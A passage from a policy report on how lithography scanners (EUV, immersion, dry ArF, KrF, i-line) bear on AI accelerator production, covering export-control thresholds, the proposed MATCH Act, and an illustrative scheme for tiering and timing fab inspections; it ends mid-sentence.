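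SADP avoids this error because the thickness of the film sets the spacing, but the cuts still have to line up. SAQP also adds its own variation. Ahmad and Wagner found that M0 lines alternate in width between 21.5 and 24 nm. Chipmakers combine both kinds of error into edge placement error, the distance between where a line's edge should be and where it is.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, falls because more steps can go wrong. Intel published a comparison, reported by SemiAnalysis, in which a single High-NA exposure replaced three standard EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps in total for a layer in one of Intel's future processes. If each of 40 extra steps ruined one chip in a thousand, the layer would lose about 4% of the chips, and ten such layers would lose about a third (0.999 to the power of 400 is 0.67).

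In 2021, AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update* reported that TSMC's 5 nm process, N5, had reached better yields than its 7 nm processes ever had, although smaller features normally make yields worse. TSMC attributed this largely to using more EUV layers, which simplified production.

Accelerators suffer more than phone chips because they are bigger. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and the yield is

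$$Y = e^{-A \times D}$$

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², while a large accelerator die can reach about 800 mm². If a process yielded 80% on the phone chip, the same defects would leave 28% of the large dies intact. Designers can recover many of the rest by building in spare cores and switching off the faulty ones, or by splitting the processor into smaller dies. So a yield figure means little unless it comes with a chip size.

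All of this raises the cost of each chip. More exposures take more scanner time, extra steps need more etching and deposition machines, and the fab spreads the expense over fewer good chips. Each wafer also spends longer in the factory.

### How many exposures a wafer takes

*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), estimates that a modern 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen of its layers are so fine that a fab without EUV has to use double or quadruple patterning. Silicon Matter's *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* gives 80–85 layers for N7+, TSMC's first process with EUV, in which four or five EUV layers replaced 10–12 DUV exposures. Replacing those EUV layers with the DUV exposures gives 85–92 exposures for a 7 nm wafer made with DUV alone. According to Tom's Hardware, up to 34 of them are for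 the finest layers.

The number of EUV layers in N5 is fairly well known. Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* gives up to 14, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* quotes ASML's chief executive at the time as saying more than ten. The DUV count is much less certain. Silicon Matter reports about 85 layers in total, with 50–55 on DUV. That would leave 30 or more for EUV, twice as many as anyone else reports, so either the total is too high or the DUV figure is too low.

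At a 2023 conference, a Shanghai group presented a design for making 5 nm wafers without EUV, using up to six masks on some layers. Chen's SemiWiki forum post *CSTIC 2023* estimates that the multi-patterned layers alone would need about 80 masks. TSMC had also considered making 5 nm wafers without EUV. In 2019 it showed a DUV version of its basic 5 nm circuit layout next to the EUV version, according to *Application-Specific Lithography* (Chen, 2024).

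| Wafer | EUV | Immersion | Older tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm class, no EUV | 0 | 35–45 | 40–55 | 85–92 |
| 5 nm class, with EUV | 10–14 | 10–25 | 40–50 | 65–85 |
| 5 nm class, no EUV | 0 | about 80 | 40–50 | 120–130 |

The split between immersion and older tools is an estimate that counts multi-patterned exposures as immersion work, allows for some single immersion exposures, and assumes that the coarse layers stay much the same from one process to the next. The real immersion share may be higher, since Tom's Hardware reports that immersion tools handle most patterning steps even at 3 nm. The exact split doesn't change the broad result that EUV does a small part of the printing on the wafers where it matters most, and that removing it at least roughly triples the immersion work.

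### What China has made without EUV

SMIC's progress is the best evidence of how far immersion tools can go. The company was shipping 7 nm-class chips in 2022, and its second-generation process, N+2, appeared in a Huawei phone in late 2023. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV.

People disagree over whether to call N+3 a 5 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found it significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and Ahmad and Wagner count it as third-generation 7 nm. They think a further step, which they call N+4, could match N5's density without EUV, but at higher cost and with less margin for error.

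Comparing chips by density alone also misses a gap in efficiency. One of Apple's low-power cores outperforms the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 by 20% on integer work, and it draws 1 watt compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of the gap comes from Huawei's designs and part from the manufacturing process. For a data centre full of accelerators, power efficiency matters at least as much as density.

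The figures for SMIC's yield and cost come mostly from people who want stricter export controls. Fedasiuk and Torres, who want tighter controls on immersion tools and an end to servicing those already in China, put the cost of SMIC's 5 nm process at 40–50% above TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. McGuire (2025), in testimony to the US Congress titled *Protecting the Foundation*, expects very low yields if China reaches 5 nm at all. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) says that multi-patterning reduces yields dramatically. McGuire and CNAS also want tighter controls. Low yields don't obviously help the case for tighter controls, though, since these sources are warning that China is succeeding.

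The bigger problem is that Fedasiuk and Torres don't say what chip size the 20% yield is for. By the formula above, a 20% yield on an 800 mm² chip corresponds to about 75% on a chip the size of the Kirin 9030, which would be a respectable result. If the 20% is for a phone chip, large accelerators would be almost impossible to make without heavy use of spare parts. It is also unclear whether the extra 40–50% applies to the cost of a wafer or of a working chip. If it applies to a wafer, and TSMC's yield were 80%, each working SMIC chip would cost nearly six times as much as a TSMC one.

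TechInsights, a chip teardown firm, has less of a stake in the policy. 3DTested quotes one of its analysts, who expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3 because of the fine metal lines but gives no percentage. Ahmad and Wagner describe the added complexity in detail but don't estimate a yield either. The 20% figure is best treated as a rough guess.

Accelerator shipments are weak evidence of Chinese production too. Fedasiuk and Torres cite reports that Huawei shipped 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, but they say most of the logic dies came from a stock that TSMC made before the sanctions. Shipments should reflect Chinese production more clearly in 2026, when that stock runs out and Huawei aims for 1.6 million logic dies.

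There would probably be enough scanners for that even at a very poor yield. A wafer holds about 80 dies of 650 mm², so at a 20% yield Huawei would need around 100,000 wafers in a year. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so immersion tools that Chinese firms bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafers. Huawei could not use all of that capacity, because many of the tools will be making other chips. But the estimate is so far above what Huawei needs that memory, packaging or other equipment is more likely to limit its output.

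The newest reports come from Huawei, partly through state media. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), systems built from its Ascend 950 are in large-scale commercial use, and the Ascend 960 should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. McGuire estimated in November 2025 that China's best AI chips were about 20% as powerful as the best American ones. He expected Huawei's figure to drop to 4% by the end of 2027, largely because it would still be using 7 nm. As CNAS points out, Huawei can partly compensate by using more chips, but this uses more electricity.

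Production is also spreading. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction, so inspectors could not assume that only SMIC's plants matter. They also could not judge what a tool can make by its label alone. Fedasiuk and Torres say SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm work.

### Stacking logic

Huawei's other route to more transistors is to stack them. Its LogicFolding design splits parts of the same processor across two or more dies, which sit face to face with very fine connections between them. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that this phone chip, the first to use the method, raises transistor density by 53.5%.

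Ahmad and Wagner caution that Huawei counts density per area of the package, so a second layer of transistors raises this figure even if the features on each die are no smaller. Two full layers would double it. A 53.5% gain therefore doesn't show that SMIC has learned to print smaller features. Stacking reduces the need for EUV but increases the need for immersion DUV, because a stacked processor uses more wafer area for the same footprint and so requires more exposures.

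### Memory and packaging

HBM consists of DRAM dies, which are made in separate fabs from logic dies and need fewer very fine layers. According to SemiWiki's summary of a 2022 ASML presentation, DRAM had about eight critical layers, about five of which used EUV at the time.

EUV helps here but is not essential. Micron, an American memory maker, built its HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, on a DRAM process without EUV. In China, Ahmad and Wagner found memory from the Chinese maker CXMT in some versions of Huawei's phone, and its density suggests a process about three generations behind the newest. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT has since announced mass production of its fifth-generation process. This was ordinary phone memory, whereas HBM also requires drilling connections through each die and stacking the dies reliably, which is difficult for reasons that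 have little to do with scanners.

Packaging uses the coarsest lithography. In many accelerators, the logic die and the HBM sit side by side on an interposer, a slab that carries the wiring between them. The interposer's lines are far wider than those on the chips. But it is much larger than any chip, so a normal scanner has to print it piece by piece.

In 2025 ASML shipped the XT:260, an i-line scanner it markets for advanced packaging, among other uses such as image sensors and displays. The scanner shrinks the mask image by a factor of two instead of the usual four. With a mask of the same size, this enlarges the usual field of 26 by 33 mm to 52 by 66 mm, four times the area. ASML claims up to four times the productivity of existing solutions. An inspectorate that ignored every i-line tool would therefore miss a new machine that ASML designed partly for assembling processors such as accelerators.

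Older tools also print the small chips around an accelerator, such as power-management and controller chips, which fabs commonly make on mature processes. SMIC's co-chief executive said that AI-related demand in the third quarter of 2026 included both types (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

No accelerator can be made without older tools, which do around half of the exposures on a 7 nm wafer. But almost every chip factory has these tools, so their presence is very little evidence that a factory can make accelerators. ASML estimates that the PAS 5500, a family of its scanners from the 1990s, produces around two-thirds of the components in the latest smartphones.

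### Could an accelerator do without fine lithography?

That argument would fail if someone could build useful accelerators on an old process. Nvidia's own specifications show what has already been possible without EUV:

| Nvidia chip | Process | EUV | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Power | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | no | 125 | 300 W | 0.42 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | no | 312 | 400 W | 0.78 |
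| H100 (2022) | 5 nm class | yes | 989 | 700 W | 1.41 |

Matching one H100 would take about eight V100s using 3.4 times the electricity, or a little over three A100s using 1.8 times the electricity. These ratios overstate the effect of lithography, because some of the gain between generations comes from better design. The A100 is perhaps the clearest evidence that immersion tools deserve attention, since TSMC made it entirely with DUV and AI companies trained large models on it.

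Chip designers have proposed going back further, to 14 nm or even 28 nm logic with memory stacked directly on top. Accelerators often wait for data, and fetching it from a separate chip uses a lot of energy, so the aim is to shorten the distance the data travels. Three-dimensional integration of this kind was one of the main subjects at an AI computing conference in Beijing in September 2026. Stacking does little to reduce the energy used by the arithmetic itself, which depends on the transistors. Heat is another problem, because the memory sits on the hottest part of the chip.

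Even these designs would need immersion. The finest wires in a 28 nm process have a pitch of about 90 nm, which an immersion tool prints in one exposure. A 14 nm process has wires at a pitch of about 64 nm and needs double patterning. So an inspector could not rely on multi-patterning to identify accelerator production, because a 28 nm accelerator might need little or none.

Dry ArF is harder to rule out than it appears from the resolution table. A good dry scanner could print the 128 nm mandrels that SMIC uses for its fins, and spacers could then divide the pitch by four. Intel made its 45 nm chips in 2007 with dry ArF tools and double patterning. But the cuts and small contact holes need sharp images and tight overlay, and Intel moved to immersion for the next generation. A fab limited to dry tools could make AI processors, but they would be many generations behind, and a large AI system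 would need enormous numbers of them.

No class of scanner can make an accelerator alone, so the last column below assumes that the class named is the best the fab owns and that the fab also has plenty of older tools.

| Tool class | Logic die | HBM | Packaging | Accelerators possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | finest 10–14 layers at 5 nm, more than 20 at 3 nm | a few of the finest layers, optional | none | Yes, including the best |
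| Immersion DUV | fine layers beside EUV, or all of them without it | most critical layers | little | Yes, at 7 nm; 5 nm looks possible but costly |
| Dry ArF | middle wiring layers | middle layers | little | Only very old or weak designs |
| KrF | upper wiring, implant layers | coarser layers | some wiring | No practical ones |
| i-line | coarsest layers | coarsest layers | interposers and other package wiring | No, but it helps to assemble them |

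## Where should the lines between tiers be drawn?

Governments already sort lithography tools to decide which ones need export licences. Export lists are meant to stop sales, while an inspectorate would use its tiers to plan visits. But the lists are the only official classification that separates scanners by what they can print, and companies and their lawyers have been looking for gaps in them for years.

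### The numbers in export law

The United States sets its thresholds in the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods under codes called Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). Two entries matter most for scanners in the August text of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026). ECCN 3B001.f.1 covers every scanner that uses light shorter than 193 nm, which in practice means EUV. It also covers scanners at 193 nm or longer if they have both a resolution of 45 nm or less and an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. ECCN 3B993.f.1 covers tools with the same resolution limit and an overlay above 1.50 nm but no more than 2.40 nm.

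Both entries calculate resolution with the half-pitch formula and fix k₁ at its minimum of 0.25, so the result doesn't depend on the photoresist. A 193 nm scanner passes the 45 nm test if its numerical aperture is at least 1.07. A dry tool's numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, so the threshold almost exactly separates immersion scanners from older tools.

The overlay in these rules is "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how accurately a scanner aligns a new pattern with one that the same machine printed earlier. Engineers at ASML have improved it a great deal. Raaijmakers, in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*, gives 3 nm for the NXT:1950i platform of 2010, 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i and 1 nm for the NXT:2050i. Combining the two tests gives this:

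| Tool | Resolution at k₁ = 0.25 | Overlay | US entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 10 nm or less | any | 3B001 |
| Immersion, NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i | 36 nm | 1.4 nm and 1 nm | 3B001 |
| Immersion, NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 36 nm | between 1.50 and 2.40 nm | 3B993 |
| Immersion, NXT:1950i as launched | 36 nm | 3 nm | neither |
| Dry ArF | 52 nm | irrelevant | neither |
| KrF | 67 nm | irrelevant | neither |
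| i-line | 140 nm | irrelevant | neither |

The Netherlands adopted the same numbers in two steps. The first rule, published in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2023), covered tools with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. A second rule (Staatscourant, 2024) raised the limit to 2.40 nm from September 2024. That brought in the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, although ASML had already needed American licences to ship them to China, according to the news site Domino Theory. The Dutch government later clarified that its controls also apply to spare parts and software updates for these machines. It widened the licence requirement again in January 2025 and replaced the whole annex that November (Staatscourant, *Bijlage behorende bij de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, 2025).

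Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023. Fedasiuk and Torres say the Japanese controls cover a broader range of equipment related to immersion lithography. Among Japanese scanner makers, the controls mainly affect Nikon, because Canon does not make immersion tools.

The American thresholds have hardly changed since December 2024, when a rule in the Federal Register (2024) amended both entries. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the government had updated its chip controls every year until then and has made no substantive change since.

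### The MATCH Act

Congress may now change the lines itself through the proposed Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill's substitute text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), adopts the definition in 3B993.f.1 without the overlay clause, so a resolution of 45 nm would be enough for a tool to be covered, even an NXT:1950i.

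The bill also combines a test for the tool with a test for the factory. "Chokepoint" equipment, including all these scanners, would face a presumption of denial anywhere in China or another country of concern. At a "key" facility, such as one that makes advanced chips, the same presumption would apply to almost any equipment under US jurisdiction, and servicing would need a licence. An old KrF scanner could therefore be shipped freely to one Chinese fab but not to another. Inspectors could similarly grade tools by both their type and the factory they are in.

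Two other features of the bill would suit inspection badly. It exempts fabs in China that foreign companies already own and run, though a scanner prints the same patterns for any owner. Apart from a fixed minimum list, it also counts a tool as a chokepoint only if no country of concern makes a comparable one in high volume. If officials added dry ArF scanners, they would have to remove them once a Chinese firm made comparable ones in high volume. That is reasonable for an export ban, which achieves little when the buyer can get the same machine at home, but an inspectorate would need to watch the Chinese machine too.

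The MATCH Act was not law in early December 2026. According to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), members introduced it in the House on 2 April and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that the bill, as introduced, named five Chinese firms and gave allies 150 days to match the controls. The committee's version allows 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension.

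*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July report carried by Senator Banks's office, said that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the bill restricting China's access to chipmaking tools. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reported that on 25 November the office of Senator Ricketts, a lead sponsor, still expected this. The Dutch foreign minister said the same day that his government was trying to stop the bill. In early December, *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (Hindustan Times) predicted that Congress would decide within weeks.

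### Four criteria and where they fail

A scanner's light source and numerical aperture are the easiest facts to establish about it. They follow from the model number, and an owner can't change them without replacing the optics. They distinguish EUV tools from immersion tools and immersion tools from the rest, but they can't distinguish an NXT:1980i that prints car controllers in one fab from an NXT:1980i that prints 7 nm processors in another.

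Some people would also put the line lower. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, written in early 2023 when news broke of an agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, calculates what older tools could print with quadruple patterning. TSMC's 7 nm processes have a minimum metal pitch of 40 nm. Quadruple patterning starts from lines four times as far apart, at a pitch of 160 nm. A dry ArF tool with an aperture of 0.93 can print those at a k₁ of 0.385. For a 64 nm pitch, typical of 14 nm-class chips, a KrF tool with an aperture of 0.80 can print the starting lines at a k₁ of 0.413. Both values are comfortably achievable. SemiAnalysis concludes that export limits would have to include dry ArF and some KrF tools to stop China expanding at those nodes. It estimates that even doubling the lithography cost of a 14 nm-class wafer would raise its total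 cost by only about 19%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the parallel lines, not the cuts and contact holes, and no company is known to have made 7 nm chips with dry tools alone. This is a good reason to keep a register of dry scanners, but a weak reason to visit every plant that has them.

**Overlay** helps rank immersion tools against one another because multi-patterning depends on it. Used alone, it would wrongly rank some EUV tools below immersion tools. SemiAnalysis puts the overlay of the NXE:3400C, ASML's main EUV tool in 2021, at 1.5 nm, which is worse than that of the best immersion machines.

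Overlay figures also depend on the test. SemiAnalysis gives 1.5 nm for the NXT:2100i and Tom's Hardware gives 1.3 nm, yet the older NXT:2050i supposedly reaches 1 nm. Scanner makers use several overlay tests, and a machine generally scores better when it aligns to a pattern it printed itself than to one printed by another machine. Export law avoids this problem by specifying one test, dedicated chuck overlay, and an inspection rule based on overlay would also have to specify one.

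Overlay can also improve after delivery, through better sensors, software or calibration. On the US list, ECCN 3B001.f.6 covers upgrade items that bring an immersion tool's overlay to 1.5 nm or below, but only if they also improve the tool's resolution. Read literally, that clause excludes a kit that improves only the overlay, although other parts of the list might still cover it.

An inspectorate could draw the lines by declared node, asking each fab what generation of chips it makes. This would cost almost nothing, and most of the world's fabs would give a true answer that was enough to place them in a tier. But an owner can change a fab's process node without buying a new scanner. The immersion tool that SMIC has reportedly tried out on 7 nm work was designed for 28 nm. It was made in China, so it never needed an export licence.

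SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that SMIC could make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by reassigning the DUV tools it already owned. The estimate covered only what those tools could do, and SMIC would also have needed much other equipment. Still, a declaration of "28 nm" can leave out that the same tools could make 7 nm chips. Even an honest declaration can mislead, because designers have proposed accelerators made at 28 nm with memory stacked on top.

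Fedasiuk and Torres argue in their AEI report that governments should regulate what a machine can do rather than rely on declarations, because buyers can acquire a tool for mature chips, refurbish it and use it for advanced ones. They would set limits on measurable properties (aperture, overlay, wavelength and immersion), so officials would no longer have to judge each buyer's plans or prove what a seller knew. The limits would apply only to tools that could make advanced chips after refurbishment, so some DUV tools would be exempt.

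They consider the objection that China could buy restricted parts through other countries and assemble the machine at home. They propose controlling vital components too, but starting with whole tools, because assembling a scanner is much harder than buying one. They also accept that tighter limits would cost ASML revenue, strain relations with the Netherlands and probably bring Chinese retaliation.

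Their argument against the declared node is convincing, but it overstates how much current law depends on that node. The two US entries already use wavelength, resolution and overlay. The larger gaps are in how the law treats different buyers and in the older immersion tools that the overlay test lets through. A capability limit is useful to inspectors because it doesn't require them to guess anyone's intentions.

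**The fab's whole set of equipment** is the only criterion that can separate two identical KrF scanners. In a fab with EUV, a KrF scanner prints wiring and implant layers on wafers that may become accelerators, while the same scanner in a power-chip plant is not used to make accelerators.

Export law already lists equipment that suggests a fab can make advanced chips. 3B001 includes etching machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, a step in making the newest transistors. 3B993 includes instruments that measure overlay on product wafers to within 0.5 nm, and 3B994 includes instruments with software for measuring non-planar transistors. A fab that relies on multi-patterning also needs unusually many deposition and etching machines per immersion scanner.

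Inspectors would need a full inventory before they knew how closely to inspect. Equipment can arrive the week after a visit, and two buildings may share one production line. A fab making 28 nm accelerators might have none of these signs. An EUV scanner in a research laboratory without the rest of a production line would look harmless, even though someone could ship it to a fab.

### What a low line costs

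Most of the published arguments about where to draw the line concern sales. According to Zhang, China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. Up to $9 billion of sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Hindustan Times article adds that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Without new DUV machines, China could not expand that production, and the supply of older memory chips would suffer too.

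ASML's chief financial officer has argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing tools. He has an interest in saying so, but Chinese suppliers are gaining ground. The broker Bernstein estimates that their share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. This matters to an inspectorate because its register would depend heavily on the makers' records. Domino Theory reported a warning from ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, that if the company stopped servicing its machines in China, it would no longer know where they were or what they were doing.

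An inspection line can sit lower than an export line because inspections don't stop a factory from buying scanners. An export threshold that is too low may deprive a car-chip maker of a machine it needs, while an inspection threshold that is too low wastes inspectors' time and makes the owner show foreigners more of the plant than necessary. Those burdens limit how low the inspection line can sit. In 2024, ASML sold 44 EUV scanners and, by Fedasiuk and Torres's count, 129 immersion scanners. The other 245 scanners it sold were older types.

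| Line drawn below | Machines from 2024 above the line |
|---|---|
| EUV | 44 |
| Immersion DUV | 173 |
| All older tools | 418 |

Inspecting immersion DUV tools as well as EUV tools roughly quadruples the number of machines and covers every class that fabs have used to make modern accelerator logic. Adding all other lithography tools more than doubles the number again. The real increase would be far greater, because most of the world's old scanners date from before 2024 and many are in plants that inspectors would otherwise never visit.

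### A grid of tools and fabs

The following scheme is an illustration that no government or institute has proposed. Each scanner starts in a tier that depends only on its light source and resolution. EUV scanners start in the heavy tier, immersion scanners in the medium tier, and older tools in a declaration-only tier, where the owner reports the machine and there are no routine visits. The 45 nm test from export law, without its overlay condition, separates immersion scanners from older tools.

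A scanner then moves up one tier if its site can make parts of an accelerator. A site qualifies if any of these is true:

- It has an EUV scanner.
- It has immersion scanners together with equipment from an agreed list for advanced chips, like the one in export law.
- It makes accelerator logic, HBM or accelerator packages, or has a contract to do so.

A declaration can therefore raise a site's tier but can never lower it. Applied to four kinds of site, the rule gives this grid:

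| Tool class | Plant with only older tools | Immersion fab for ordinary mature chips | Accelerator packaging plant | Fab able to make accelerator logic or HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | heavy; site joins last column | heavy; site joins last column | heavy; site joins last column | heavy |
| Immersion DUV | medium; site joins second column | medium | heavy | heavy |
| Dry ArF, KrF, i-line | declaration-only | declaration-only | medium | medium |

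Six cases show how it works:

| Case | Starting tier | Can the site make accelerator parts? | Final tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400C in a fab that makes only phone processors | heavy | yes, it has EUV | heavy |
| NXT:1980i in a 28 nm fab for car chips | medium | no | medium |
| Chinese-made 28 nm immersion tool on trial at SMIC for 7 nm | medium | yes, SMIC already makes 7 nm chips | heavy |
| KrF scanner in an EUV fab | declaration-only | yes | medium |
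| Identical KrF scanner in a power-chip plant | declaration-only | no | declaration-only |
| ASML's XT:260 i-line scanner in a plant that packages accelerators | declaration-only | yes | medium |

The phone-processor fab is the one that could trade EUV machines freely with other members under MIRI's draft treaty. Its current product does not affect its tier here. The KrF scanner in the EUV fab adds little work, because inspectors are already there and only need to count it.

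The car-chip fab is the hardest to place. If its owner secretly began making 28 nm accelerators, the fab would still look like an ordinary mature fab and would stay in the medium tier under the rule. Moving immersion fabs to the declaration-only tier would make such a switch very easy to hide, so the grid has no immersion fabs in that tier. Moving them all to the heavy tier would catch the switch sooner, but would take inspectors away from the fabs that make far better accelerators.

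### Upgrades and moves

Under export law, improving an immersion scanner's overlay can move it from one entry to another. In this scheme it would stay in the same tier, because the scheme drops the overlay test. An upgrade can still change how much the machine produces, and for EUV the differences are large. The NXE:3800E exposes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor, the NXE:3600D. The earlier ceiling of 2,760 wafers a day for ten machines would be only 1,920 at the older speed, so an inspector who only counted machines would miss a 44% increase in maximum output.

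Owners could report any upgrade that raises a scanner's output by more than 1%, the threshold that ECCN 3B993.f.3 of the Commerce Control List uses for items that upgrade listed EUV and immersion scanners. At 2,760 wafers a day, a 1% increase adds about 10,000 wafers a year, or some 800,000 dies of 650 mm² before yield losses. The site's tier would not change, but inspectors would recalculate its maximum output.

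Moves up a tier should take effect immediately. A site would join a higher column on the day a qualifying machine arrived or the site signed a contract for accelerator parts, and the owner would have to report either event in advance. A scanner sold to another fab would take the tier of its new site. For example, the power-chip plant's KrF scanner would become medium tier if an EUV fab bought it.

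Sites should move down a tier more slowly than they move up. An owner can stop making accelerators in a day and start again just as quickly, so a change of product should not lower a site's tier right away. A site with qualifying equipment would drop only after inspectors had confirmed that the equipment was gone and the register showed where it went. A site that qualified only through its products could drop after a fixed period, perhaps a year, in which inspectors found no accelerator parts.

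The list of advanced equipment would need regular revision. The MATCH Act would have US officials review their list every year for five years, and a yearly review seems sensible for an inspectorate too.

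## How often would each tier be inspected?

The published proposals for inspecting fabs contain no timetable, although Scher and colleagues ask for continuous on-site verification at data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible today, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

The IAEA starts with a quantity, then sets a time limit, a detection probability and a number of person-days, in that order. The same steps can produce an inspection timetable for scanners. Each step here is an illustration, and several of the inputs are guesses.

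### Step 1, an illustrative significant quantity

Eight kilograms of plutonium counts as a significant quantity because it is roughly enough for one bomb. Accelerators have no such natural threshold, so the parties to an agreement would have to pick one.

One way to set inspection frequency is to start from the size of computing site that a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would find it difficult, though not impossible, to conceal a site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also estimate that roughly a million existing AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after a careful search of ownership records. A few thousand new chips would add little to that total, so this illustration uses a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The threshold should fall as records of existing chips improve.

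The next step is to convert that into scanner time. Most of the immersion tools that Chinese firms bought in 2024 belong to a series that exposes 275 to 330 wafers an hour, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. At 275, a machine that never stopped would make 2.4 million exposures a year. Suppose it works half the time on accelerators, and each 7 nm-class wafer needs 40 immersion exposures:

$$\frac{275 \times 8{,}760 \times 0.5}{40} \approx 30{,}000 \text{ wafers a year}$$

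If each wafer holds 60 dies of about 800 mm² and 20% of them work, one scanner supports 360,000 good dies a year. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip of about that size, performs a little under a third as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100. If the dies matched the A100, a year's output would therefore equal about 114,000 H100s.

On these assumptions, one immersion scanner makes a significant quantity in ten and a half months, and a fab with ten of them does so in about a month. That requires every other tool in the fab to keep up, as well as a supply of memory and packaging.

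The answer moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Wafers per scanner a year | Good dies | H100-equivalents | Time for ten scanners to make 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30,000 | 360,000 | 114,000 | 32 days |
| 5% yield | 30,000 | 90,000 | 28,000 | 129 days |
| 50% yield | 30,000 | 900,000 | 284,000 | 13 days |
| Scanner works 80% of the time | 48,000 | 580,000 | 182,000 | 20 days |
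| Everything low: 25% use, 45 exposures, 5% yield | 13,000 | 40,000 | 13,000 | about 290 days |
| Everything high: 330 wafers an hour, 80% use, 35 exposures, 50% yield | 66,000 | 2 million | 625,000 | 6 days |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 50, and yield alone accounts for a factor of ten. Yield is also the figure outsiders know least about, so inspectors would learn more from a fab's yield records than from a more exact measure of scanner speed.

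A 5 nm process without EUV needs about 80 immersion exposures per wafer, so the scanner could process only half as many wafers as at 7 nm. At the same 20% yield, it would support 180,000 dies. If each die matched an H100, the total computing power would be higher than at 7 nm, and would remain so at any 5 nm yield above about 13%.

By the same arithmetic, Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate of several million wafers is a fair description of what the scanners China bought in 2024 could print. They get their count of about 90 machines by applying China's 70% share of immersion sales to ASML's total for the year. At 2.4 million exposures each, 90 machines would make 216 million exposures. At 40 exposures per wafer, that is 5.4 million wafers with the scanners running nonstop, or 2.7 million at half use. The estimate isn't a forecast, since few of those machines will print only 7 nm wafers. The count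 of 90 would also be off if the 70% is a share of sales value rather than of machines sold.

At 12 good dies per wafer, Huawei would need four or five scanners to meet its 2026 target of 1.6 million dies. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China has several hundred. An inspectorate therefore could not ignore an immersion fab just because it was small.

ASML's current EUV scanner exposes 230 wafers an hour. If it runs half the time and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, it can support about 50,000 wafers a year. At an assumed 50% yield, that gives 1.5 million H100-class dies, or 13 times the computing power from one immersion scanner. Ten such machines would make a significant quantity in under three days.

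### Step 2, an illustrative conversion time

No inspectorate could visit every three days, but none would need to. A wafer spends months in the fab before it yields a chip, and inspectors can stop a violation at any point in that time. This production time is the equivalent of conversion time for nuclear material.

The durations in this step are assumptions, which an inspectorate would replace with figures from fabs' production records and scanner makers' installation logs. A common rule of thumb allows a day to a day and a half for each mask layer, so the 85–92 exposures of a 7 nm wafer made without EUV would take three to four and a half months. Fabs can rush a few priority wafers through faster, but a violator who wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 26,000 wafers and could not rush them all. The cautious choice is therefore the low end of the range, three months.

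A stolen scanner takes longer because engineers have to dismantle, ship and reassemble it, then print test wafers until its image and overlay are good enough. If that also takes three months, the first dies appear six months after the theft. If an owner removes one immersion scanner the day after an annual count, it will have supported six months of output by the next count, about 57,000 H100-equivalents, which is still below the threshold. Fedasiuk and Torres add that these tools need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff. The thief would therefore need a service engineer at about the time the first dies came out.

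Misuse is the faster route. The owner leaves every scanner where it is and loads masks for accelerators. Inspectors who come once a month will find wafers no more than a third of the way through the process, and inspectors who come once a quarter will find the first ones nearly finished. The violator will also have a good deal of work in hand, which a state that expelled the inspectors could try to complete. For a fab with ten scanners, all turned to accelerators the day after a visit, the amounts are:

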